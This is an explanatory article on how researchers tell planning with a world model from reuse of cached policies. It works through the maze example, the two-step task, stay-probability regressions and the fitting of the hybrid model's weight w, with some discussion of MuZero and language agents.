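# Measuring whether trained agents plan with a world model or reuse cached policies

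## What separates planning from a cached policy?

In psychology and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions and receives their results, such as a rat in a maze, a person on the way home, or a program that plays chess. An agent *plans* when it works out, at the time of decision, what each available action would lead to. To do this it needs a *world model*, its knowledge of which states follow from which actions. An agent can instead reuse a *cached policy*, which is a mapping from situations to actions (or to numbers that rank the actions) stored from earlier experience. It then acts without working out consequences.

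*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) illustrates the difference with the trip home from work. The usual route takes almost no thought. But if somebody at home has asked for toilet paper, the traveller needs a different route, and finding it takes a mental map that includes the shop. Most evenings nobody asks, and planning and habit produce the same trip. An observer who saw only those evenings could not tell which was at work, or predict what would happen on the evening of the request. Researchers face the same difficulty with trained AI systems, whose behaviour in familiar conditions can be faultless whether they plan or reuse a cached policy.

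### A maze with four boxes

Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, has exact terms for the difference. Sutton and Barto (2018), in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a small maze. A rat enters and turns left or right. Each turn leads to a different fork, where the rat turns again and reaches a box. The two boxes beyond the left fork hold 0 and 4 units of food, and the two beyond the right fork hold 2 and 3.

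Each place the rat can be in (the start, a fork, a box) is a *state*, and each turn is an *action*. The food is the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. A *transition probability* is the chance that taking an action in one state leads to a particular next state. In this maze every transition probability is 1 or 0, though a faulty door could make one 0.7. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onward. An *action value* is the total reward it can expect if it takes a particular action first and chooses well afterwards.

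| State | Turn | Leads to | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | left | left fork | 4 |
| Start | right | right fork | 3 |
| Left fork | left | box with 0 | 0 |
| Left fork | right | box with 4 | 4 |
| Right fork | left | box with 2 | 2 |
| Right fork | right | box with 3 | 3 |

*Model-free control* chooses actions using only the last column, which is learned directly from past reward. The rat looks up the two numbers for its current location and takes the action with the larger one. It doesn't even need the numbers, since "left at the start, right at the left fork" is a complete cached policy for the best path. *Model-based control* uses the third column and the contents of the boxes to work out the last column when a decision is due.

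### Filling in the last column

A model-free learner gets its numbers from *prediction errors*, the gap between what it expected and what it got. In the version that Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives under the name Q-learning, the agent takes an action, notes the reward and the state it lands in, and computes

error = reward + best stored value in the new state − stored value of the action just taken.

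It then changes the stored value to close some fraction of the gap. Suppose the fraction is one half, every stored value begins at zero, and the rat happens to go left and then right on each run. On the first run, the first turn brings no food and leads to a fork whose stored values are both zero, so the error is zero and nothing changes. The second turn brings 4 units of food where the rat expected none, so the error is 4 and the stored value for "right at the left fork" rises to 2. On the second run, the first turn leads to a fork with a stored value of 2, so "left at the start" rises from 0 to 1, and "right at the left fork" then rises to 3. After the third run, the two values are 2 and 3.5. The food's effect on the stored values moves back through the maze one step per run, and both values gradually approach 4.

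A planner needs none of these runs if it has the transitions and the rewards. For each action, it finds the best value obtainable from each state that might follow, multiplies that value by the probability of reaching the state, and adds the results. The best turn at the left fork yields 4 and the best at the right fork yields 3, so going left at the start is worth 4 and going right is worth 3. If a faulty door sent the rat to the wrong fork three times in ten, left would be worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7 and right would be worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3, so left would still be better.

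### What each method costs

Suppose the best box now holds 1 unit of food instead of 4. Sutton and Barto imagine putting the rat directly into that box, so that it discovers the change without making any turns. A planning rat corrects one entry in its model, the amount of food in that box. The next time it is at the start, it computes 1 for left and 3 for right, so it goes right.

The model-free rat has tasted the same poor meal, but no action led to it, so none of its stored values has changed. Its value for "left at the start" is still 4. With the learning rule above, it goes left three more times as that value falls from 4 to 3.25 and then to 2.5. On the fourth run it turns right, because the value stored for going right is 3. Drummond and Niv (2020), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, explain why the rat could not avoid these extra runs by updating its stored values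 more cleverly. A cached value is a single sum of all the reward expected to follow, and the agent has not kept the parts of the sum, so it cannot work out how the poor meal changes the total.

The advantage that planning seems to have in a maze with four boxes may shrink in larger mazes, because each further layer of forks doubles the number of paths. Ten turns give 1,024 paths, and twenty give over a million. Looking up a stored value takes almost no computing time however long the path is. Jensen ran both kinds of agent on a small grid with a cliff along one edge, and the planner needed less experience to find a good route but much more computing time per attempt.

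Practical systems therefore tend to mix the two, searching a few steps ahead and then reading off a cached value for whatever lies beyond. Drummond and Niv compare this to expert chess players, who in the middle of a game rarely look many moves ahead and rely on a sense of which positions tend to be good. The mixture inherits some of the cache's stiffness. A rat that plans only one turn ahead, and trusts its stored value for the left fork, still goes left after the box has lost its food, even though it did consult a world model. (The successor representation, a stored prediction of which states will follow, is another compromise.)

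### From Tolman's maps to two controllers

Psychologists argued about this distinction long before anyone wrote the equations. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a stimulus and a response, and that the animal learns nothing about the reward itself. Edward Tolman replied that rats learn something closer to a map. The best evidence for his side was latent learning. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes how rats that had wandered through a maze without any reward later learned the way to food faster than rats new to it. This supports Tolman because a rat wandering through the small maze with all four boxes empty can still learn which turn leads where, even though every prediction error is zero and the column of action values stays blank.

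In *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, Delmore interprets Tolman's 1948 paper on cognitive maps as part of a continuing dispute among behaviourists. Delmore rejects the common reading that the paper marked Tolman's break with behaviourism.

Mazes provided imperfect evidence of planning because animals may have special mechanisms for navigating space, or may simply approach things they like. The next generation of researchers used levers and food pellets instead, and tightened the definitions. Dolan and Dayan call behaviour *goal-directed* if it reflects knowledge of what the action brings about and if the animal wants that outcome at the moment of choice. A *habit* is behaviour that past reward established and that continues regardless of what the outcome is now worth. In the standard test, outcome devaluation, researchers make a trained reward undesirable and then check whether the animal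 still works for it. Moderately trained rats mostly stopped pressing the lever, but heavily trained rats continued.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, turned this pattern into a computational theory. They modelled goal-directed action as search through a tree of future states and habit as the use of cached values, and proposed that the brain runs both systems and follows whichever is less uncertain about the action in question. Early in training, the planner is less uncertain because it can apply each new experience to every state at once, whereas cached values spread back from the reward only gradually. With practice, the cached values become about as reliable as the planner's. Each step of search also adds some error, so the planner's advantage shrinks for actions far from the reward.

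In their simulations of a rat that presses a lever and then goes to the food tray, the cache took control of the lever press with practice, while the planner kept control of the visit to the tray, one step from the food. Rats show roughly this pattern, though the paper describes the evidence about the tray as less persuasive, and the simulations were meant to reproduce the shape of the results rather than fit them numerically. For simplicity, the model also treats the two systems as strictly separate, although the paper notes that the brain circuits are intertwined. The lasting contribution was to treat a habit as a cached value with an update rule, whose influence on behaviour an experimenter could try to estimate. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task to estimate this influence in people.

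### Three meanings of "model-based"

Engineers often use "model-based" to describe how an agent was trained, while psychologists usually use it to describe how the agent chooses. A separate question is whether the agent has a world model at all. An agent can easily meet some of these three criteria and not others, even in the maze. In each case below, the agent has sampled the poorer box directly and has not run the maze since.

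| Agent | Did training use a world model? | Does the agent hold one now? | Does it consult one to choose? | Next turn at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that learned from real runs only | no | no | no | left |
| Program that practised in a simulated maze, since deleted | yes | no | no | left |
| Overtrained rat that knows the layout | no | yes | no | left |
| Program with a map that its programmer supplied | no | yes | yes | right |

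The program that practised in simulation follows a design called Dyna, in which a world model generates imaginary experience and the program uses ordinary prediction errors to learn stored values from it. Its training was model-based in the engineer's sense, but it chooses actions by looking up those values. A human counterpart to the overtrained rat is Drummond and Niv's example of someone who has moved house and, deep in conversation, takes the turn towards the old address. That person knows where they live but doesn't use the knowledge when making the turn.

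The gap between training and choice is just as wide in serious systems. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns its own world model and uses it to search through possible futures before each move. Even the middle question is hard to answer for MuZero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the model does not have to predict what the screen or board will look like. It is trained to predict rewards, values and the program's own policy, so training does not directly encourage it to represent anything that makes no difference to those.

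Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested how search contributes to MuZero's performance. They used eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Go on a small board, and scored each version of MuZero from 0% (an untrained network) to 100% (the full program). A version that searched throughout training but took its network's proposed actions at test time, without search, had a median score of 90.3%. A version that never looked more than one step ahead, in training or at test time, reached 46.7%. Most of the benefit of planning came from using search to train a good cached policy. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a pendulum-swinging task, where search at test time still helped a great deal.

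A score under familiar conditions cannot show how an agent would respond to a change, so Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on a few Pac-Man-style mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly, and too much search lowered scores. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator helped somewhat more, but scores still levelled off well below what training directly on the new mazes would have achieved. The search relied on a stored policy and stored values that did not fit the new mazes, just as the one-turn planner relied on its stale 4. Planning with a world model therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will adapt at once. Whether it does depends on how far it searches before falling back on the cache, and on whether the cached values are still accurate at that point.

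MuZero is a *deep reinforcement learning agent*, one of the two families of AI system that researchers have given the psychologists' tests. Such an agent is a many-layered neural network that takes in a state and outputs actions or action values. It learns from reward by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Its cached policy would be stored in those weights, which are shared across states, with no separate table row for "left at the start".

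A *language agent* is a language model, a network trained to produce text, that acts over several steps and reads the results of its actions. Its weights could hold a cached policy too, as a tendency to respond to a familiar kind of situation with a familiar kind of action. Its input text could also hold one, as a line such as "if the test fails, run it again."

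## How does the two-step task tell them apart?

Outcome devaluation gives an experimenter one good test of each animal. Daw and colleagues built a task that repeats a small version of that test on every trial. The value of the second-step options keeps changing, and the experimenter checks each time whether the subject adjusts its first-step choice.

### One trial

The person lies in a brain scanner, sees two Tibetan characters, A and B, in coloured boxes, and has two seconds to pick one. The screen then shows one of two second-stage states, a or b, which differ in colour and have two characters each. The person picks again and sees either a pound coin or a zero.

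Choosing A leads to state a on 70% of trials and to state b on the other 30%. Choosing B leads to b on 70% and to a on 30%. The likely moves are called *common transitions* and the unlikely ones *rare transitions*. Each of the four second-stage characters has its own chance of paying, which drifts over the session. Seventeen adults played 201 trials each, in three blocks of 67, and kept a fifth of the money they won on screen.

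The task distinguishes a planner from a cached policy mainly through its rare transitions. When a rare transition leads to a reward, the reward is in the state that the other option usually leads to, so a planner favours the other option while a cached policy favours the one just chosen. If A always led to a, a win in state a would make both favour A, and we couldn't tell them apart by their choices. The transitions can't be too random either, because at 50% each way, A and B would be worth the same to a planner.

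The drift keeps people learning. After every trial, the computer adds a small random amount to each chance of reward (normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.025) and turns it back if it reaches 0.25 or 0.75. Over a hundred trials, these steps typically add up to about 0.25, half the permitted range, so a good character can become a poor one within a session. The drift should also discourage habit, because cached values have little chance to become reliable. Daw and colleagues found no significant trend towards habit as the session went on. The two strategies can be told apart without drift, however. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) reports that simulated agents produced the same contrasting patterns when every chance of reward stayed fixed at 0.5.

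The transition probabilities never changed, and the researchers told participants so in advance. They also explained that each first-stage option led mainly to one state, without saying which, and gave everyone 50 practice trials with different characters. This makes it less likely that someone who ignored the transitions had simply failed to learn them. The computer also shuffled the characters between left and right, so repeating a choice meant picking the same character again, even if that required a different button.

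The second choice makes the task sequential, because a planner at the first stage has to judge each state by the better of its two characters. At the second stage there is nothing further to look ahead to, so both methods just compare the rewards each character has been giving. Only first-stage choices can distinguish the two methods.

Planning earns almost no extra reward in this design. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated agents across a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness, and found that winnings hardly differed between wholly model-free agents, wholly model-based agents and mixtures of the two. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) got the same result in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* with agents tuned to win as often as possible. The model-free agent won on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%, while an agent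 choosing at random would win on 50%.

Kool and colleagues trace this partly to the features that make the task informative. Rare transitions send the planner to the wrong state three times in ten. The chances of reward stay within a narrow band, so those of any two characters differ by only about one sixth on average. And because each state has two characters, both states usually offer at least one with a decent chance of reward. The task can still distinguish the strategies, but a person who plans little in it may be able to plan and has lost no money by not doing so.

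### A reward in the unexpected place

The arithmetic is easier with one action in each second-stage state, which Akam and colleagues also use. Suppose every value starts at 0.5 and the learning rate, the fraction of each prediction error that the agent corrects, is also 0.5. The agent picks A, a rare transition takes it to state b, and it receives a reward of 1.

The simplest model-free rule for this task is *direct reinforcement*, which credits the final reward straight to the first-stage choice:

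new value of A = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75

B stays at 0.5, so the agent now leans towards A. Which state the reward came from doesn't enter the sum. (The Q-learning rule from the maze would have left A unchanged on this trial, because it moves A towards the stored value of state b, and that was still 0.5 when the agent arrived. The fitted model that Daw and colleagues use allows a blend of the two rules.)

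A planner applies the same correction to state b, which rises to 0.75 while state a stays at 0.5. It then works out both first-stage options from the transition probabilities:

value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

So the planner becomes more likely to choose B, the option it did not choose on this trial. Dolan and Dayan describe this as crediting the reward correctly, because B is more likely to lead back to the rewarded state, even though it did not produce the reward this time.

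The planner's preference is also weaker, with a gap of 0.10 between A and B compared with 0.25 for direct reinforcement. Because the transitions are random, a planner's gap between A and B is always 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the gap it has learned between the values of the two states.

### Four bars

Other trials work the same way. If the agent picks A, reaches state b by a rare transition and wins nothing, direct reinforcement lowers A's value to 0.25. The planner instead lowers the value of state b. This reduces B's value more than A's, so the planner stays with A after the loss.

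Real agents don't always take the option with the higher value. The usual assumption is that the probability of repeating A depends smoothly on the gap:

probability of staying = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × (value of A − value of B)))

The 5 in the formula determines how strongly values affect choice. Feher da Silva and Hare use this number in their simulations because it is close to the median estimate for the people in the original experiment. The table shows the formula's results for all four kinds of trial, each starting from values of 0.5.

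| Previous trial, after choosing A | Direct reinforcement: A, B | Stays with A | Planner: A, B | Stays with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.75, 0.50 | 78% | 0.675, 0.575 | 62% |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.75, 0.50 | 78% | 0.575, 0.675 | 38% |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.25, 0.50 | 22% | 0.325, 0.425 | 38% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.25, 0.50 | 22% | 0.425, 0.325 | 62% |

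The percentages are *stay probabilities*, and papers on the task nearly always draw them as four bars in this order. Direct reinforcement gives two high bars followed by two low ones, because staying depends only on reward (a main effect of reward). The planner gives high outer bars and low inner ones, because reward makes staying more likely after a common transition and less likely after a rare one (a reward-by-transition interaction). These effects cancel out, so reward has no effect on average.

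An agent that averaged the two sets of values before choosing would stay 71%, 59%, 29% and 41% of the time, showing both effects. An agent that planned on some trials and repeated winning choices on others would produce a similar pattern, so the bars can show that both influences are present, but not how they combine.

### The regression behind the bars

To test for the two effects, researchers fit a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. In the form that Feher da Silva and Hare write out, it is

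probability of staying = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + βᵣR + βₜT + βᵣₜRT)))

R is +1 if the previous trial was rewarded and −1 if it wasn't. T is +1 for a common transition and −1 for a rare one. Their product, RT, is +1 on the two outer bars and −1 on the two inner ones. The constant β₀ measures any general tendency to repeat a choice regardless of what happened. A positive βᵣ indicates direct reinforcement, and a positive βᵣₜ indicates planning. In the table, direct reinforcement corresponds exactly to βᵣ = 1.25 with the other coefficients at zero, and planning to βᵣₜ = 0.5 with the others at zero.

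Some researchers calculate two indices directly from the four stay probabilities instead of fitting a regression. *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action* defines a model-free index as the sum of the two stay probabilities after reward minus the sum of the two after no reward. Its model-based index adds the stay probabilities after rewarded common and unrewarded rare transitions, then subtracts those after rewarded rare and unrewarded common transitions. With the numbers above, direct reinforcement scores about 1.1 on the model-free index and zero on the model-based index, while the planner scores zero and about 0.5.

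These clean results depend on the starting values. Every row of the table begins with A and B equal, but in a real session earlier trials have already changed the agent's values. If one state yields more reward than the other for long stretches, even direct reinforcement can produce an interaction. The regression also includes only the most recent trial, although the agent's values reflect many earlier ones. Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, treat the regression as an approximation to a fuller learning model that tracks the values from trial to trial. They still used the simpler regression as their main measure in online samples of 548 and 1,413 people.

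### What seventeen people did

Daw and colleagues let the coefficients vary from person to person and tested whether their population averages differed from zero. Reward had a main effect (p < 10⁻⁸), which a purely model-based account can't explain. The interaction between reward and transition was also significant (p < 0.00005), and a purely model-free account can't easily explain it. The transition had no reliable effect by itself (p = 0.5), as both accounts predict. People also had a strong general tendency to repeat their choices.

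A group average like this could come from people who each used both planning and habit, or from a mixture of people who used only one or the other. The individual estimates suggest that some people used both and others used only one. Of the 17 people, seven showed both a positive effect of reward and a positive interaction, seven showed only the reward effect, and three showed only the interaction.

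Those counts are less certain than the group result. In 201 trials a person sees only about 60 rare transitions, and roughly half of them end in a reward, so each of the two rare-transition bars is based on about 30 choices. A stay probability estimated from 30 choices has a standard error of around nine percentage points, while the planner's high and low bars in the table are only 24 points apart. The individual estimates also depend partly on the group's data, because the analysis pulls each person's coefficients towards the population average. A missing interaction in one person is therefore weak evidence that the person never plans.

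The group pattern has held up. *Model-Based Planning Deficits in Compulsivity Are Linked to Faulty Neural Representations* reports a reward coefficient of 0.55, an interaction of 0.20 and a constant of 1.46. The constant alone corresponds to staying about 81% of the time, so the tendency to repeat a choice influenced those people more than either kind of learning. Interaction scores from the two halves of each person's data had a reliability of 0.71, which is respectable for comparing people in a large sample but rather low for judging any one of them. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* also found both effects in people with alcohol use disorder, with coefficients of 0.66 for reward and 1.35 for the interaction.

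### A prediction error that reflected the transitions

The brain scans tested an assumption about the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain. Earlier imaging studies had repeatedly found that activity there rises and falls with reward prediction errors, and most researchers took these to be the errors of a separate model-free system. If they were right, the signal should not reflect the transition structure, even in people whose choices clearly reflected it.

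The two kinds of error differ in the worked example. After the surprise win in state b, direct reinforcement values A at 0.75 and the planner values it at 0.575. Suppose the agent picks A again and another rare transition takes it to state b, which is worth 0.75. The error is zero relative to the model-free value but +0.175 relative to the planner's value, meaning the outcome was better than expected.

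Daw and colleagues computed model-free and model-based errors for each person, first when the second-stage state appeared and again when the coin or zero appeared. They then tried to explain the brain activity using the model-free errors and the difference between the model-based and model-free errors. If the signal were purely model-free, the difference would not help explain the activity.

Adding model-based value helped explain activity on both sides of the ventral striatum (p < 0.005 on the right and p < 0.05 on the left). The result was similar but weaker in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that researchers associate with expected value. People whose choices were more model-based also had a more model-based signal in the right ventral striatum. How model-based their choices were was measured by the weight *w* from the hybrid model, a fitted model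 that mixes the two kinds of value. This weight accounted for 28% of the variation in the signal between people.

As a further check, the researchers repeated the four-bar analysis with brain activity in place of stay probability. They took activity at the start of trials in which the person was about to repeat the previous choice, and sorted it by what had happened on the previous trial. Activity was higher after a reward, as direct reinforcement predicts. The interaction was not significant across the group (p > 0.4), though it tended to be larger in people with a higher *w*. This analysis therefore supports a model-based contribution only through differences between people, and 17 people is a small sample for measuring those differences.

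The finding still challenges the view that two controllers learn separately and compete only over the final choice. Daw and colleagues suggest one alternative, in which prediction errors computed with a world model train a cached policy. The cache would gradually store what the planner recommends, and the agent could later act on it without further planning. This resembles Dyna's training on simulated experience. It would also blur the distinction the task is meant to draw, because a cached response could have been learned through planning.

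Brain imaging can't establish that the striatum works this way. Many of the theories concern dopamine, a chemical messenger that seems to broadcast prediction errors, but the scanner measures blood oxygen. As the paper acknowledges, the blood-oxygen signal probably also reflects input from the cortex and local activity, so its model-based part may have a different origin from its model-free part.

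Recordings from single neurons avoid the problem of relying on blood oxygen. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* describes 661 neurons in two macaques that performed a version of the task. Model-based and model-free values both appeared again, most clearly in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region, where 30% of neurons tracked only model-based value and 18% tracked both. Neurons in the caudate and putamen, two parts of the striatum, had responses to rewards that resembled prediction errors. But model-free values were less prominent there, and less specific to the striatum, than the researchers had expected from the 2011 results.

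The two experiments differ in species, brain region and experience. The human volunteers had 50 practice trials, whereas the monkeys had trained extensively before the recordings began. According to the paper, so much training may have shifted the monkeys towards planning, or they may have learned to infer which state was currently rewarded and then responded to that inference with a stored rule.

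## How is the model-based weight estimated?

The hybrid model of Daw and colleagues uses the whole record of a session, whereas the four bars reflect only the previous trial. The model goes through the transitions and rewards in order, updates separate sets of model-free and model-based values after every trial, and gives a probability for each possible next choice. Researchers fit it by searching for the settings that make the person's actual choices most probable. One of these settings is the *model-based weight*, w.

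### The equations

Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*, write out the hybrid model in six equations. The first updates the value of the second-stage character that the agent has just chosen:

new value = old value + α₂ × (reward − old value)

Here α₂ is the learning rate at the second stage. Model-free and model-based control share these values.

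The next equation updates the model-free value of the first-stage choice, say A:

new Q_MF(A) = Q_MF(A) + α₁ × (Q₂ − Q_MF(A)) + α₁ × λ × (reward − Q₂)

Q₂ is the value of the chosen second-stage character before the reward arrived. The first correction moves A's value towards Q₂. The second passes back to A a fraction λ, the *eligibility parameter*, of the surprise at the end of the trial. When λ is 1, the Q₂ terms cancel and the rule becomes direct reinforcement. When λ is 0, a reward changes Q₂ now and affects A only on later trials, as in the maze. In the worked example, every value starts at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5 and the agent wins. A's new value is 0.75 if λ is 1, 0.5 if λ is 0, and about 0.64 if λ is 0.57.

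The model-based values come from the transition probabilities and the better character in each state:

Q_MB(A) = 0.7 × (best value in state a) + 0.3 × (best value in state b)

Q_MB(B) = 0.3 × (best value in state a) + 0.7 × (best value in state b)

The hybrid model then mixes the two values of each option:

Q(A) = w × Q_MB(A) + (1 − w) × Q_MF(A)

It also adds a constant p, the *choice stickiness*, to whichever option the agent chose last time. A positive p captures the general tendency to repeat choices. The last step turns values into probabilities with the *softmax* rule:

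probability of A = exp(β × Q(A)) / (exp(β × Q(A)) + exp(β × Q(B)))

The *inverse temperature* β sets how closely choices follow values. When β is 0, the agent picks at random, and when β is very high, it always takes the better option. With two options, the rule gives the same curve as the earlier formula for staying, with β in place of the 5.

If each stage has its own learning rate and inverse temperature, the hybrid model has seven free parameters: α₁, α₂, β₁, β₂, λ, p and w. Shahar and colleagues also tried a version with one learning rate and one inverse temperature for both stages. In their data from 554 people, the seven-parameter version fitted better even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

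### What a weight of 0.39 means

Return to the agent that picked A, reached state b by a rare transition and won. With direct reinforcement, A and B are worth 0.75 and 0.5 to the model-free learner. To the planner they are worth 0.575 and 0.675. The median w that Daw and colleagues found was 0.39, which gives

Q(A) = 0.39 × 0.575 + 0.61 × 0.75 = 0.682

Q(B) = 0.39 × 0.675 + 0.61 × 0.5 = 0.568

If we ignore stickiness and set the inverse temperature to 5, this gap gives a 64% chance of staying with A. The purely model-free agent stays 78% of the time, and the pure planner 38%.

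The gap between A and B is 0.25 − 0.35w, so the options tie when w is about 0.71. An agent with a w of 0.6 would still lean towards A on this trial, even though the planner's values have the larger weight, because they favour B by less than the model-free values favour A. Since w is a weight on values, a w above 0.5 doesn't guarantee that the agent will favour the planner's option.

The weight w is also not the share of trials on which someone plans, although an agent that planned on 39% of trials and used model-free values on the rest would behave almost the same. In this example, it would stay with A 62% of the time.

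On a trial like this, stickiness matters as much as either kind of learning. The median p in the original experiment was 0.11. Adding it to A raises the chance of staying from 64% to 75%, and even a pure planner would then stay 51% of the time. Leaving p out of the fitted model would make some of this repetition look like an effect of learning.

### From choices to an estimate

The *likelihood* of a set of parameters is the probability that the model with those parameters gives to the whole sequence of choices, which is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. *Maximum likelihood* fitting picks the parameters that make this product largest. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

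Suppose an agent faced the trial above ten times, always from the same starting values, and stayed with A six times. If β is 5 and p is 0, the best-fitting w is 0.48, which makes the probability of staying 60%. The best-fitting w would be 0.23 if the agent had stayed seven times and 0.71 if it had stayed five times, so changing one choice in ten moves the estimate by about a quarter of its range.

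A real session provides far more data, but the model also has seven parameters to estimate. Daw and colleagues had nearly 400 choices from each person, counting both stages. Guessing would give a log-likelihood of about −276 for that many choices, while the hybrid model reached a median of −200.6. This median corresponds to an average probability of about 0.60 for each choice the person made, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The model fit better than chance for all 17 people, but much of their behavior remained unpredictable.

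There is no formula for the best parameters, so a computer starts from a guess and improves it step by step. This search can stop at parameters that are better than any close to them but not the best overall, so researchers repeat it from many random starting points. *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* describes 100 such searches per person.

The same work adds *priors*, which are assumptions about which parameter values are plausible before seeing the person's choices. The estimates are then the values that maximise the likelihood multiplied by the prior. The priors for inverse temperature and stickiness came from earlier experiments, while w had a flat prior, which favours no value. An informative prior prevents absurd estimates when data are scarce, but it also moves estimates towards the researcher's assumptions.

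*Hierarchical fitting* estimates the prior from the group. It estimates each parameter's average and spread across people together with each person's own values, and pulls uncertain individual estimates towards the average. The choice of procedure can change the result substantially. When Daw and colleagues fitted each person separately, the median w was 0.39, and the middle half of the group ran from 0.29 to 0.59. They later refitted the same choices to get steadier values for the brain analysis, letting only w differ between people and giving everyone the same learning rates, stickiness and other settings. The mean w was then 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.31. A median and a mean aren't strictly comparable, but neither number should be treated as a fixed property of those 17 people.

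### Is the extra parameter worth having?

A fitted model with more parameters always fits at least as well as a simpler version of itself. *Model comparison* tests whether the improvement is larger than the extra parameters would produce by chance. Daw and colleagues compared the hybrid with four simpler versions.

| Fitted model | Log-likelihood, all 17 people | People for whom the hybrid fitted significantly better | Probability of being the most common type |
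|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | −3,364 | – | 0.92 |
| Model-free only | −3,418 | 5 | 0.031 |
| Model-based only | −3,501 | 14 | 0.002 |
| Hybrid with λ fixed at 0 | −3,452 | 14 | 0.001 |
| Hybrid with λ fixed at 1 | −3,392 | 4 | 0.049 |

The hybrid won every comparison for the group as a whole. The median λ of 0.57 also differed significantly from both 0 and 1, which suggests that people learned the value of a first-stage choice partly from the final reward and partly from the second-stage value. (For this test to mean anything, Daw and colleagues had to let the estimates of λ and w go outside the range from 0 to 1.)

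Support for the hybrid was much weaker at the individual level. Adding model-based values improved the total log-likelihood by 54, an average of 3.2 per person. For one extra parameter to be significant for an individual, the improvement needs to be only 1.92, but just five people exceeded that. Those five must therefore account for more than half of the total gain. The last column of the table comes from a Bayesian analysis that allows different people to follow different fitted models. It estimated that 48% of the population were hybrid learners and 18% were purely model-free learners.

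Other studies use scores that penalize each parameter. The *Akaike information criterion* (AIC) is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood. The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) multiplies the number of parameters by the logarithm of the number of observations instead of by two, so its penalty is larger in all but tiny datasets. Lower is better for both. Kool and colleagues computed both scores for 197 people who each played 125 trials of the original task. The hybrid had a lower AIC than a purely model-free version (52,537 versus 52,663) but a higher BIC (55,880 versus 55,449). The model-based values had improved the log-likelihood by about 1.3 per person. An extra parameter has to improve it by more than 1 to lower AIC and by more than 2.4 to lower BIC.

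In the same data, adding two stickiness parameters, one for repeating a choice and one for repeating a key press, improved the total log-likelihood by 2,455. Adding model-based values to the model-free ones improved it by 260. The model-based influence, which interests researchers most, is therefore modest compared with the large effect of repetition, which has nothing to do with reward.

### Why w is hard to pin down

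Different parameters can produce nearly the same choices, which is part of why the weight is hard to estimate. On the surprise-win trial, an agent with a w of 0.39 and an inverse temperature of 5 stays 64% of the time, and so does a purely model-free agent with an inverse temperature of 2.27. The two agents can be separated only on other trials. After a win that follows a common transition, for example, the first stays 72% of the time and the second still stays 64%. Someone who plays 201 trials has perhaps 70 of that kind, which gives a stay probability a standard error of between five and six percentage points, so chance alone could easily hide the eight-point difference.

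Random choices also directly weaken the evidence about w. If β is close to 0, the agent almost ignores its values, so w has almost no effect on its choices. A low learning rate has a similar effect, because the values change so little that the two kinds of control lead to similar choices. After the surprise win, the model-free agent and the planner differ by 40 percentage points with a learning rate of 0.5, but by only 9 with a learning rate of 0.1, although small differences can still add up over many trials.

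In *Better than maximum likelihood estimation of model-based and model-free learning style*, Yazdani, Vahabie and colleagues found this pattern in simulations, where errors in w were large when learning was slow or choices were noisy. They also report that fitting often returns extreme values of w, and that these are the least trustworthy. Extreme values are common in published data too. In the *Cost-Benefit Arbitration* experiment that used the original task design, at least a quarter of the w estimates were 0.00, but this is weak evidence that a quarter of the participants never plan.

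Yazdani and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't rely on the fit alone. They simulate many agents with known weights and describe each by summary measures, such as its stay probabilities. They then find the simulated agents that most resemble the real person and average their weights. This reduced the error in simulations, but the method still depends on the hybrid model, which generated the simulated agents.

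A wrong fitted model can bias w even with unlimited data, because the model's parameters absorb any influence it leaves out. *Cost-Benefit Arbitration* includes a check for one such error. Its main analysis let only w differ between high-stakes and low-stakes trials, while a second analysis let every parameter differ. In the second analysis, the inverse temperature changed with the stakes in both experiments, but w changed in only one. Without such an analysis, researchers could mistake more careful choosing for more planning. The fit would also return a w between 0 and 1 for an agent that uses neither of the hybrid's two strategies.

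### Parameter recovery and repeated testing

*Parameter recovery* shows how much error the fitting itself creates. Researchers simulate agents with known parameters, fit the simulated choices as if they came from people, and compare the estimates with the true values. Kool and colleagues did this with 200 agents on their version of the task, which they designed so that planning would earn more reward. The correlation between true and estimated values was 0.68 for w, 0.82 for the learning rate, 0.27 for λ and 0.25 for the inverse temperature.

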